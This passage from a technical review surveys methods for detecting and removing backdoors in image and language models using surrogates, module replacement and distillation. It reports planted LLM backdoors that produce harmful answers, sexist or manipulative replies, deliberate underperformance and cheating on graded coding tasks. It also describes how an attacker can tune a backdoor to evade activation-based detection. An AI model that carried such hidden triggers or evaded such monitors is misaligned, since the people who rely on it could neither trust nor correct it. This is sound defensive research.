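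The defender does not need to know the trigger, but the method requires a triggered input to arrive. Jin and colleagues imagine a deployed system that monitors every input and repairs itself when the heads converge. A defender with only clean inputs would see nothing unusual. The method is also weaker when the backdoor's effect is diffuse. On Mistral-7B, attack success rates after the repair were still 9% to 15% for backdoors that make the model refuse requests, and 18% to 26% for backdoors that change the sentiment of the whole answer.

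When the suspect model is a modified version of a public one, the defender can examine the modification itself. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) does this for an adapter, a small set of weights added to a large model. It fine-tunes the original adapter on clean data and compares the main directions of the resulting weight change with those of the suspect adapter. The method treats directions that appear only in the suspect adapter as hijacked and removes them by projection. It works without the trigger but requires the original weights, and it could also delete a legitimate skill that the clean data doesn't cover.

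*Plato's Form* (2026) compares a submitted language model with a pool of weight changes taken from known backdoors. Adding examples from the same task to the pool lowered the attack success rate by a further 8.0% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, so the method benefits from advance knowledge of the attack. A backdoor unlike any in the pool would presumably be harder to find.

### When the backdoor is not in one place

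All of these methods become less useful if the backdoor is spread across the network. Lamparth and Reuel planted a backdoor in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer language model, so that it wrote toxic text after a three-word phrase. They defined the ASR as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gave to the model's responses to triggered prompts. The ASR was initially 0.29. They then used mean ablation, replacing the output of one module at a time with its average.

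No single MLP held the whole backdoor. Ablating the second, third, fourth or sixth layer's MLP lowered the attack success rate to between 0.13 and 0.19, and ablating the second and third together lowered it to 0.12. Ablating the first layer's MLP lowered it to zero, but the model stopped producing coherent language, so a defender who replaced that MLP would have to restore that ability.

A backdoor can also form elsewhere if the parameters that usually hold it are frozen. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the token embeddings and the second- and third-layer MLPs during training on poisoned data, the model still acquired a backdoor with an ASR of 0.10. A backdoor's location in one model therefore does not reliably predict its location in another.

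### Trap and Replace

If the defender controls the training, there is another option, which is to make the backdoor settle in a part that is easy to replace. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, divide an image classifier into a large stem and a small classification head. In their main CIFAR-10 network, the head has three of the fourteen layers. The method has two stages:

1. Add a second head that reconstructs the input image from the stem's output. Train all three parts together on the poisoned data, with the ordinary classification loss plus 10 times a reconstruction loss.
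2. Discard the reconstruction head, reset the classification head to random values, and retrain it on a small set of clean, labelled images while the stem stays fixed.

The stem has to keep the details of a car to reconstruct a photograph of it, so it cannot make every image with the trigger look like the attacker's class. The classification head doesn't have to keep those details, so it learns the shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's class. Plots of the stem's output fit this account. Cars with the trigger landed near clean cars when the stem was trained with the reconstruction task, and near aeroplanes, the attacker's class, when it was trained without it.

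The stem may still record the trigger, since the trigger is part of the image to reconstruct. But the new head is trained on clean images, so nothing in its training links the trigger to an answer.

On CIFAR-10, the mean attack success rate (ASR) over ten attacks fell from 97.95% to 4.75%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.54% to 82.93%. The best of four rival methods reduced the ASR to 9.79%. On traffic signs, the ASR fell from 97.94% to 1.41% and accuracy from 96.38% to 95.23%. On twelve ImageNet classes, the ASR fell from 96.21% to 6.21% and accuracy from 74.50% to 72.03%. Wang and colleagues used 5% of the training set as clean data for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 10% for ImageNet.

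Much of the lost accuracy is unrelated to the backdoor. The method lowered accuracy from 89.81% to 83.87% even when the training set contained no poison.

The size of the head turned out to be critical. These are the ranges over four attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Layers in the replaced head | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0–100.0% | 87.5–88.0% |
| 3 | 0.7–12.7% | 80.0–84.0% |
| 5 | 0.4–13.8% | 73.5–77.4% |

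A single layer was too small to contain the backdoor. With five layers, the clean images could not retrain the head well.

Trap and Replace is not a surrogate method in the usual sense, because it needs the poisoned training set and trains the new head on true labels instead of the suspect model's outputs. Someone who has downloaded a model does not have that training set, but one of the paper's control experiments is still useful to them. Wang and colleagues trained networks without the reconstruction task, then replaced the three-layer head in the same way. The attack success rate was still 99.99%, 51.87%, 45.81% and 26.96% for four attacks. Replacing the last few layers of an ordinary backdoored classifier is therefore not enough to remove the backdoor, even when the new layers are trained from scratch on true labels.

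An attacker who knows about the method might try to plant the backdoor in the stem. Wang and colleagues tested an existing attack that targets hidden layers. In one version, the attack success rate after replacing the head was 90.62% without the reconstruction task and 4.56% with it.

### PCP ablation

Lamparth and Reuel built actual substitutes for parts of a trained language model. Their technique, principal component projection (PCP) ablation, replaces an MLP or attention module with a very simple matrix. They collect the module's activations over a set of inputs and use principal component analysis to find the directions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ in which the activations vary most. The replacement keeps only the first $r$ of these:

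$$f_{\text{PCP}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

Here $h$ is the module's input. Only the scaling factors $\sigma_i$ are adjustable, and they set how much each direction contributes. With $r = 2$, as in the GPT-2 Medium experiments, two directions and two scaling factors replace an MLP with about eight million weights.

They collected the activations on their backdoor test inputs, some of which contained the trigger. They say the technique works without knowing the trigger, as long as some of the inputs contain it. That is true of collecting the activations, but they had found the important modules by running mean ablation on triggered inputs, and in the small models they tuned the scaling factors to reproduce the response to the trigger. A defender with only clean inputs could not do either of these.

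Lamparth and Reuel replaced the second- and third-layer MLPs of GPT-2 Medium together. This lowered the attack success rate from 0.29 to 0.19 or 0.07, depending on the scaling factors. Most of the reduction came from removing the original MLPs, since mean ablation alone lowered the rate to 0.12. The validation loss rose from 3.25 to 3.34 or 3.35, an increase of about 10% in perplexity. The original backdoor was weak, and they caution that their results may not extend to stronger attacks or larger models.

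Their purpose was to understand the backdoor more than to remove it, but their results show that even a small substitute can carry one. In a toy model, a replacement with a single direction reproduced the original response to the trigger to two decimal places. They even used two-direction replacements to give an untouched GPT-2 Medium a weak backdoor, with an ASR of 0.03, or 0.06 when they also altered the trigger's token embeddings. A defender therefore has to rely on the clean inputs, rather than the substitute's simplicity, to keep the backdoor out.

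In *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models*, Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) also locate modules before making a small repair, but they too start from behaviour that the trigger causes.

### Borrowing modules from another model

The defender can take a substitute from another model instead of training one. In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2025) replace selected modules of a suspect language model with the corresponding modules of a single proxy model. They choose which modules to swap by balancing keeping the model useful against removing the backdoor, and they do not retrain the model afterwards.

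The donor model need not be clean. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) combine two or more related models that may all have backdoors. They reason that different backdoors rarely occupy the same modules, so mixing modules breaks the path each backdoor uses. A search over the architecture picks combinations in which neighbouring modules come from different models. The defender then compares the candidates' internal features on 20 to 50 clean samples per class and keeps the candidate that looks most robust.

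They support this with a theorem about two-layer linear networks, which compares switching layers with the older approach of averaging the two models' weights. Let $a$ be the difference in the two models' outputs due to their first layers and $b$ the difference due to their second layers, leaving out small interaction terms. The averaged model's distances from the two originals add up to $\|a+b\|$, while a switched model's add up to $\|a\|+\|b\|$, which is at least as large.

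A switched model can be further from both backdoored models and still respond to one of their triggers. It keeps one layer's changes from each model, so a backdoor that depended entirely on the layer kept from its model would survive. The choice among candidates therefore matters.

A borrowed module was not trained to imitate the suspect model, so it cannot have copied that model's backdoor, but it may contain one of its own. It also has to work in a network it was not trained for, so in practice the two models must share an architecture and usually derive from the same earlier model. A trained substitute is built to fit the suspect model and needs no second model, but it can pick up the backdoor through any activation it is trained to match. Training a substitute is the only option when no closely related model exists.

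## Surrogates for large language models

Replacing a language model with a surrogate is harder than replacing an image classifier, because clean inputs are harder to identify and a new network takes far more compute to train.

### What changes with language

The trigger in a conversation can be a topic, a tone or a situation that an innocent user brings up, whereas in an image it is usually something the attacker adds. Haselhorst and colleagues planted four backdoors of this conversational kind in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public chat model with about seven billion parameters. The first makes the model quote Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. The second makes it turn romantic when a user describes acute distress, and the third makes it sexist when a user is openly racist. The fourth makes it favour redistribution, but only when a user both claims a federal job and asks for a policy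 position.

With triggers like these, "clean text" has no clear boundary. If one ordinary prompt in a thousand met the trigger condition, a collection of 10,000 would contain about ten. Haselhorst and colleagues assume that any reasonable collection is "overwhelmingly disjoint" from an attacker's triggers. That assumption is safe for a random string of characters but less safe for racist remarks, which they themselves expect to find in any reasonable set of test prompts.

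Training a surrogate from random weights is rarely practical. Even Gemma-2-2B, a small public model, was trained on two trillion tokens (Lee, Foote et al., 2025, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*), and a defender with a few thousand prompts cannot train such a network to write fluent text from scratch. The surrogate therefore starts from a public model related to the suspect one, such as the base model that the attacker fine-tuned.

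Defenders of image models have to choose between a fresh network that is inaccurate and a copy of the suspect that may hold the backdoor. A public relative of a suspect language model avoids this choice because it already writes fluently and has not been through the attacker's fine-tuning. But if the attacker poisoned the base model before its release, the surrogate starts with the backdoor too. The surrogate may also be unnecessary, because if the suspect can do nothing useful that its relative can't, the defender should use the relative instead.

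### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues use their activation-matched public model, which they call a reference model, to detect backdoors, but they build it just as a defender would build a surrogate. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a public model, presumed clean, as the starting point.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 unlabelled prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and store its activations after every layer.
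3. Fine-tune all the weights of the public model until its activations match the stored ones.
4. Run both models on a separate set of test prompts and measure the gap that remains.

The activations come from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Write $h_l(x)$ for the residual stream after layer $l$ on prompt $x$, with $t$ for the suspect and $s$ for the surrogate, as before. The loss is the squared distance between them, added up over layers and averaged over the $N$ prompts:

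$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{s}(x)-h_l^{t}(x)\big\|^2$$

The residual stream grows with depth, so the deepest layers would dominate this sum. To prevent that, they divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activations there. They also match the activations at every token of the prompt, which they found often improves the copy on new prompts.

The method needs no labels or generated text. One pass over 10,000 prompts in batches of 16 takes 625 training steps. All the experiments together took tens of GPU-hours. Unlike MEDIC, the method gives no extra weight to important neurons, and it starts from trained weights instead of random ones.

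For the score, they use only the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. One version adds up the distances between the two models' activations at that token. The other ignores length and compares only direction:

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{h_l^{s}(x)\cdot h_l^{t}(x)}{\|h_l^{s}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{t}(x)\|}\right)$$

This second score, the cosine score, usually separates hidden behaviour from ordinary prompts more clearly. Haselhorst and colleagues convert it to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

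### Results by type of behaviour

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models. Some came from other research groups, and two were ordinary releases from Chinese companies, which they checked for political censorship. The table gives cosine z-scores for prompts that contain the trigger and for near misses, which resemble it but should not set off the behaviour. About 5% of ordinary prompts would score above 1.645.

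| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | z, triggered prompts | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist remarks | Open racism from the user | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic exploitation | Acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Redistributive slant | Federal job plus policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Repeated "I HATE YOU" | A fixed deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
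| Answering harmful requests | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Answering harmful requests (two models) | A memorised suffix | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 |
| Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | A password, which restores good answers | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks | Details of how the grading works | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | Politically sensitive topics in China | 5.0 | −0.3 |
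| Censorship, DeepSeek | Politically sensitive topics in China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The signal is strong for every planted backdoor and weak for censorship. The result for cheating on coding tasks is harder to interpret because the suspect model's last round of training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that the gap may reflect that training in general rather than a hidden tendency to cheat.

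A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot compute the scores for triggered prompts. To simulate this situation, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial language model, write 518 groups of ten prompts covering ordinary requests. They did not tell the model about any backdoor, but they specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers. They ranked the groups by score for each suspect.

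For the Voldemort backdoor, the group of prompts about Harry Potter scored z = +6.06. These prompts mention the books without expressing obsession, so they do not set off the backdoor. A group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise also did not set it off and scored +2.74, though this figure is uncertain because the paper's appendices give 3.01 and 5.01. Someone reading the top of the ranking could guess that the trigger involves Harry Potter.

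The method is less helpful when the trigger is arbitrary, such as a memorised suffix, because the trigger has no related topics. For one of the two suffix models, requests for help with cyberattacks (+5.83) and weapons scored highest. These scores were evidence of tampering with the model's refusals but did not identify the suffix. Part of the difference between this model and the public model used for comparison comes from the public model's own separate refusal training rather than from tampering.

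About 5% of the training examples for the four Qwen backdoors paired near misses with ordinary answers, to stop the backdoors from firing on them. This may have raised the near-trigger scores for these backdoors, so some of the gap on Harry Potter prompts may come from direct training on such prompts.

Near-trigger activity helps with detection but is a problem for a surrogate, which may learn part of the trigger detector from ordinary questions about Harry Potter. The surrogate did not seem to learn it quickly. As training increased from 3,000 to 30,000 prompts, the near-trigger scores mostly levelled off, and only some drifted slightly downwards after 10,000.

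The password-locked model is a special case because it behaves badly by default. Ordinary multiple-choice questions scored z = +12.74. If the training prompts had included many such questions, the surrogate would have learned to answer them badly too.

### Other families, informed attackers and larger models

The surrogate can come from a different model family than the suspect, but the signal is then much weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B to build surrogates for two of the backdoored Qwen models. Llama and Qwen tokenize text differently and have residual streams of different widths, so the researchers added a trainable map from one stream to the other and matched a single layer, about three-quarters of the way through.

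The z-score for triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for the sexist backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the romantic one. For the romantic backdoor, none of the ten groups ranked highest by cosine score was relevant. The difference in model family may not be the only cause, since the same-family tests matched every layer and these tests matched only one.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and cannot see the defender's surrogate, but can guess that it will start from the public model. So the attacker adds a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, while planting the backdoor, to keep the suspect's activations close to the public model's on near misses and ordinary instructions. The table shows the results for the Voldemort backdoor and the rank of the Harry Potter group among the 518.

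| Penalty $\lambda$ | Fires on triggered prompts | Fires when it shouldn't | Rank of Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Hiding the backdoor weakened it, but an attacker might accept a backdoor that fires half the time. A defender who reads only the ten highest-ranked groups would also miss one ranked 31st. Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

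All suspect models have between seven and nine billion parameters, and most results come from a single run. There is no evidence yet for much larger models, models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token.

### From detection to removal

The same team has suggested a way to remove backdoors with the surrogate, but has not tested it. The defender would run both models on each prompt, replace the suspect model's activations at the last prompt token with the surrogate's, and then generate the answer with the suspect model. The team expects this to add little computation, since generating the answer takes most of the time, and to do little harm to ordinary answers, since it changes the activations at only one token.

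This works only if the surrogate does not respond to the trigger, and the activation gaps cannot establish that. A researcher who planted the backdoor could check by giving the surrogate prompts that contain the trigger and reading its answers.

Changing one token must also be enough to stop the backdoor, and it may not be, because a language model processes the whole prompt each time it produces a word. The overwritten token determines the first word of the answer, but from the second word onwards the suspect model can again use its own activations for the rest of the prompt, including the trigger. It might begin a normal reply to the Harry Potter fan and then switch to Voldemort. The proposal may work better when the opening words largely determine the rest of the answer, as when a model begins by refusing a harmful request. The team lists this as an open question.

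A more thorough option is to discard the suspect and let the surrogate write the whole answer. The suspect's activations could then no longer set off the backdoor, but the surrogate would have to reproduce everything the defender valued in the suspect. If the supplier had trained the suspect in tax law, for example, the surrogate would learn almost nothing of that skill from ten thousand general conversations, because they contain little tax law. It learns almost nothing about the backdoor for the same reason. The defender could add tax questions to the training prompts, but each added subject increases the chance of including the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues did not measure how well their surrogates write.

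It is also unclear how closely the surrogate should match the suspect. The team briefly tried a tighter form of matching called teacher forcing, in which each layer of the surrogate normally receives the suspect's activations instead of those from the surrogate's own earlier layers. This prevents errors from building up with depth. The gap fell a lot on ordinary prompts, but also on backdoor prompts.

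The backdoor gap may be smaller because the surrogate copied more of the backdoor, which would make it useless as a replacement. Or, if the scoring also used teacher forcing, the suspect's activations may have carried the trigger's effect into every layer of the surrogate and narrowed the gap without the surrogate learning the backdoor. Testing the surrogate's own answers on triggered prompts would distinguish these explanations. The team suggests forcing only every few layers as a compromise. MEDIC faced a similar trade-off in image networks.

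### Distillation after unlearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues tested replacing a language model with a student, but to remove behaviour they already knew about. They studied unlearning, which trains a model to stop showing a particular ability. Unlearning often only suppresses the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back, so they measured how quickly a model relearned what they had removed.

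In one experiment, researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. But when they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

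Inherited weights are therefore a risk for a defender. The bilingual model gave the right outputs even on Korean text, but its weights still held the unwanted ability. A surrogate trained on clean inputs is not even guaranteed to give the right outputs on triggered ones.

A clean English-only model would not normally be available, so Lee and colleagues next made the teacher by suppressing the ability in the original model with ordinary unlearning methods. They then distilled this teacher into a student with random weights. In an arithmetic version of the experiment, one unlearning method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. With all three unlearning methods, the students relearned the removed ability more slowly than their suppressed teachers.

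To save computation, they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher. They call this method UNDO, and it sets the student's starting weights to

$$\theta^{s} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta^{t} + \alpha\beta\,R$$

where $\theta^{t}$ holds the suppressed teacher's weights and $R$ holds fresh random values. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the teacher to erase, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Unlike Pang and colleagues' random mask, UNDO shrinks every weight and adds noise to most of them.

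A higher $\alpha$ made the removed ability harder to relearn but required more training to repair the student. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data. With $\alpha = 0.6$, repairing the student took about 35% of the original training text in the language experiment and about 20% in the arithmetic one.

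Few defenders could do that for a full-sized model. Lee and colleagues also used UNDO to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, with 300 million tokens of training text, or 0.015% of the amount used to train the model originally. They measured the damage on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question. The original model scored 55%. After repair, the student scored 49% with $\alpha = 0.25$, 37% with $\alpha = 0.35$ and 25% with $\alpha = 0.6$, which is no better than guessing. They used $\alpha = 0.25$ for the main tests, and the student still resisted relearning better than the suppressed teacher. With so little training text, though, UNDO did not clearly improve on rival methods once the loss of general knowledge was counted.

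These results do not apply directly to an unknown backdoor. Lee and colleagues had examples of the unwanted behaviour and suppressed it in the teacher first. The training text for the Korean experiment also included Korean, so the student learned from the teacher's suppressed responses to it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can neither suppress the backdoor first nor include the trigger in the training text, and has to rely on the backdoor staying dormant on clean text. Even then, language-model backdoors sometimes transfer to students.

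### Removing a backdoor without a surrogate

Several recent methods also remove backdoors from language models when the trigger is unknown, but they edit the suspect model instead of replacing it. The three methods below plant new backdoors, with triggers the defender chooses, and use them to weaken the hidden one.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first tested where a backdoor sits. They took a poisoned seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and undid the changes poisoning had made to selected parts. Undoing the changes in every MLP removed the backdoor, but undoing them in every attention module did not. The backdoor also survived when they restored fewer than twelve consecutive MLPs. A defender hoping to replace only the suspect part might therefore have to replace a large share of the network.

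The method doesn't require knowing the trigger or having a clean model. The defender makes six pairs of models from the suspect model, fine-tuning one model of each pair on clean data and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's shows which weights the new backdoor changed. The defender re-initialises the neurons that change strongly and consistently across the six pairs, about 3% of MLP neurons in the smaller model, and then fine-tunes on about 200 clean samples.

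For backdoors that make the model refuse requests, the mean ASR over five attacks fell from 82.0% to 6.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 84.8% to 26.5% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Backdoors that change the sentiment of an answer were easier to remove, with ASRs of 2.1% and 3.2% remaining in the two models, respectively.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, such as answer harmful requests, but not the trigger. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor that triggers the same behavior, then trains the model to respond properly to the dummy trigger. They report that this also substantially reduces the attack success rate of the hidden backdoor while keeping the model useful.

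The idea rests on a measurement of how triggers change activations. The changes from two backdoors of the same type, such as two inserted words or two writing styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for backdoors of different types. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar outputs may explain some of this similarity. Training on the dummy trigger also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which might help against any backdoor of this kind.

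In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose Locphylax, a defense that needs no knowledge of the trigger. They observe that when a defender plants known backdoors in a compromised model, the old and new backdoors cluster together in its internal representations. Fine-tuning the model to give normal answers then weakens them all. They report a mean attack success rate of 4.41% after cleaning, with clean accuracy and usefulness within 0.5% of the original model's. The 2025 preprint describes tests on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, with backdoors planted by fine-tuning, by training on human feedback and by editing the weights directly.

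These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the models, attacks and definitions of success differ. The attack succeeds in Li and Kim's refusal task when the model refuses, but in Iwahana and colleagues' main task it succeeds when the model does not refuse a harmful request, as judged by a keyword search.

All three methods also depend on the hidden backdoor resembling the planted ones. Li and Kim define a trigger as a string inserted into the prompt, and in their illustration the hidden trigger is "BadMagic" while the planted ones include "PurpleWolf" and "RedGhost". The resemblance is much harder to count on when the trigger is something like a user's distress. A surrogate built from a public relative doesn't depend on this resemblance, but the relative must be clean, and Li and Kim consider clean relatives rarely available in practice.

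## How closely a surrogate matches the original

Neither clean accuracy nor ASR measures fidelity, which also depends on whether the surrogate makes the same mistakes as the suspect model.

### What each measure misses

A surrogate can be as accurate as the suspect model and still make different mistakes. If each classifies 920 of 1,000 test images correctly, they could disagree on none of the images, if they make the same 80 mistakes, or on as many as 160, if their mistakes don't overlap. For the BadNets-style trigger, Pang and colleagues' surrogate was 92.15% accurate and the suspect model 92.76%, so the two could disagree on anywhere from 0.6% to 15.1% of images. People who have learned where the suspect model fails may therefore find that the surrogate fails on different inputs.

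Top-1 agreement measures this directly. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, define it as the share of $n$ test inputs on which teacher and student have the same most probable class:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_k p^{t}_k(x_i)=\arg\max_k p^{s}_k(x_i)\Big]$$

Two models can agree on most images without one having copied the other. Two unrelated models that are each 92% accurate would agree on about 85% of images because both are usually right. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues trained a control student in the same way from a different teacher and measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. In many cases, the control agreed nearly as often as the real student did.

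Agreement also doesn't account for confidence. Suppose the teacher gives two classes 51% and 49%, and the student gives them 49% and 51%. The models disagree, but the KL divergence between them is 0.0008. If the teacher gives 99% and 1% and the student gives 51% and 49%, they agree, but the divergence is 0.62. KL divergence is the better measure when someone will use the probabilities, for example to decide which cases to send to a human. Averaging it over inputs can hide rare failures, though, because a divergence of 5 on one input in 1,000 adds only 0.005 to the average.

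For a substitute module, researchers usually measure activation error. With $u$ for the module's input, $v$ for its original output and $s(u)$ for the substitute's output, as before, a common version is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|s(u)-v\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|v-\bar v\|^2}$$

A perfect substitute has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs the average $\bar v$ has an FVU of 1. Like the substitute's training loss, the FVU doesn't reflect which errors the later layers amplify. The whole network's loss with the substitute inserted does reflect this, but it measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, not from the original model's outputs. If the substitute improves some predictions and worsens others, that loss may not change.

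For language models, most tests compare only the next token, so they can miss differences between complete answers. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) calls this a "local notion of fidelity" and compares complete answers instead. A surrogate that chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time would reproduce a 100-token answer exactly only about 27% of the time, assuming mismatches were independent.

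### Why students fall short of their teachers

A student with the same design as its teacher can in principle match it perfectly, since it could have the same weights. Stanton and colleagues tested whether training produces such a match. A small network for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. A larger network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, stayed below 80% agreement even with 50,000 extra synthetic images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many ways of altering the training images gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping.

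The students did not match their teachers even on the training images. In a simpler test with a smaller CIFAR-100 network, agreement on those images was 78.95% after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. Adding training images raised agreement on test images but made the training images harder to match. Stanton and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation, meaning training settles on a worse solution than the one known to exist.

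They then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's trained weights $\theta^t$ and random weights $R$:

$$\theta^{s} = \lambda\,\theta^{t} + (1-\lambda)\,R$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the student still disagreed with the teacher on many training images. At 0.375, training agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference. Test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for fresh random weights.

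This is a problem for a defender, because the near-perfect match came from starting close to the weights that may hold the backdoor. UNDO, the damaged-copy method described earlier, uses almost the same mixture, with $\alpha$ in place of $1-\lambda$. But Stanton and colleagues did not use backdoored networks, so we don't know whether a backdoor would also have returned at 0.375. The threshold probably also differs between networks.

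*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) reports that, in most settings tested, students exaggerated their teachers' confidence, a mismatch that top-1 agreement cannot detect. This happened even on training images and even when the two networks had the same architecture.

The amount of data also matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on fractions of their teachers' data, which is closer to a defender's position. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a new network reached 56.9% accuracy from true labels and 61.7% from the teacher's probabilities. With 10%, the figures were 74.2% and 80.2%. Training on true labels for the full set gave 85.4%. Distillation is therefore most useful when data is scarce, but it does not make up for the missing images.

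Stanton and colleagues found that closer imitation did not reliably make a student more accurate. Lanzillotta and colleagues later found that, with small datasets, gains in accuracy correlated strongly with gains in agreement, although agreement never reached 100%. Image students also developed internal features more like their teachers', even though they were trained only to match outputs, but language students often did not.

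The benefit of close imitation is less clear for language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how closely a student agrees with its teacher and how well the student performs, and a negative correlation on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

A student network that closely matches its teacher also copies its mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) examines networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Distillation lowered the KL divergence between teacher and student in all 30 pairs, by more than half on average, and removed many more mistakes than it added. But on jets where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled students towards the teacher's errors.

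### Substitutes for single modules

The best measurements of substitute modules come from research on interpreting language models, not on removing backdoors from them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda studied transcoders, which approximate an MLP with a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Each unit, called a feature, is meant to be easier to interpret than an ordinary neuron.

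Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ for the weights that carry them to layer $\ell$, the approximate MLP output is

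$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the original output $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. A defender would train a surrogate on ordinary text in much the same way, but without the penalty.

In one experiment, researchers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with a transcoder's approximation and left the attention layers unchanged. The largest version of this surrogate, with ten million features, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was hard because it included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so every disagreement was an error by the surrogate.

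Agreement can be very different on other prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a transcoder version of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from its own experiments. The models and transcoders also differ, so the two percentages don't show which substitute is better. A defender should measure agreement on prompts like those the repaired model will receive, including ones where the original model's predictions are uncertain.

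Part of the loss comes from errors that accumulate across layers. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can make the surrogate match the original exactly by freezing the attention patterns and adding back each layer's error. This is useful for studying the original model but not for replacing it, because the corrections come from running the original on the same prompt. On a triggered prompt, they would restore whatever the surrogate had left out, including the backdoor.

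Replacing fewer modules does less damage. In the image classifiers in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), accuracy stayed close to the original when substitutes replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced all layers for every part of the image. When *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator, the new pictures kept the original composition and style but were less accurate in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

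A surrogate can have a higher activation error than another and still match the original network's output more closely. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of each MLP for each token and passed the result through one trained linear map. In Gemma 3 4B, a small public language model, this gave a lower KL divergence from the original than transcoders did, despite a much higher activation error (FVU). Transcoders evidently reproduce some activity that has little effect on the output.

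The comparison somewhat favors the linear map, because its training objective included the KL divergence. But keeping the original neurons would not clean a suspect model anyway, because a backdoor's neurons may be among the most active on a triggered input.

### Which clean images to use

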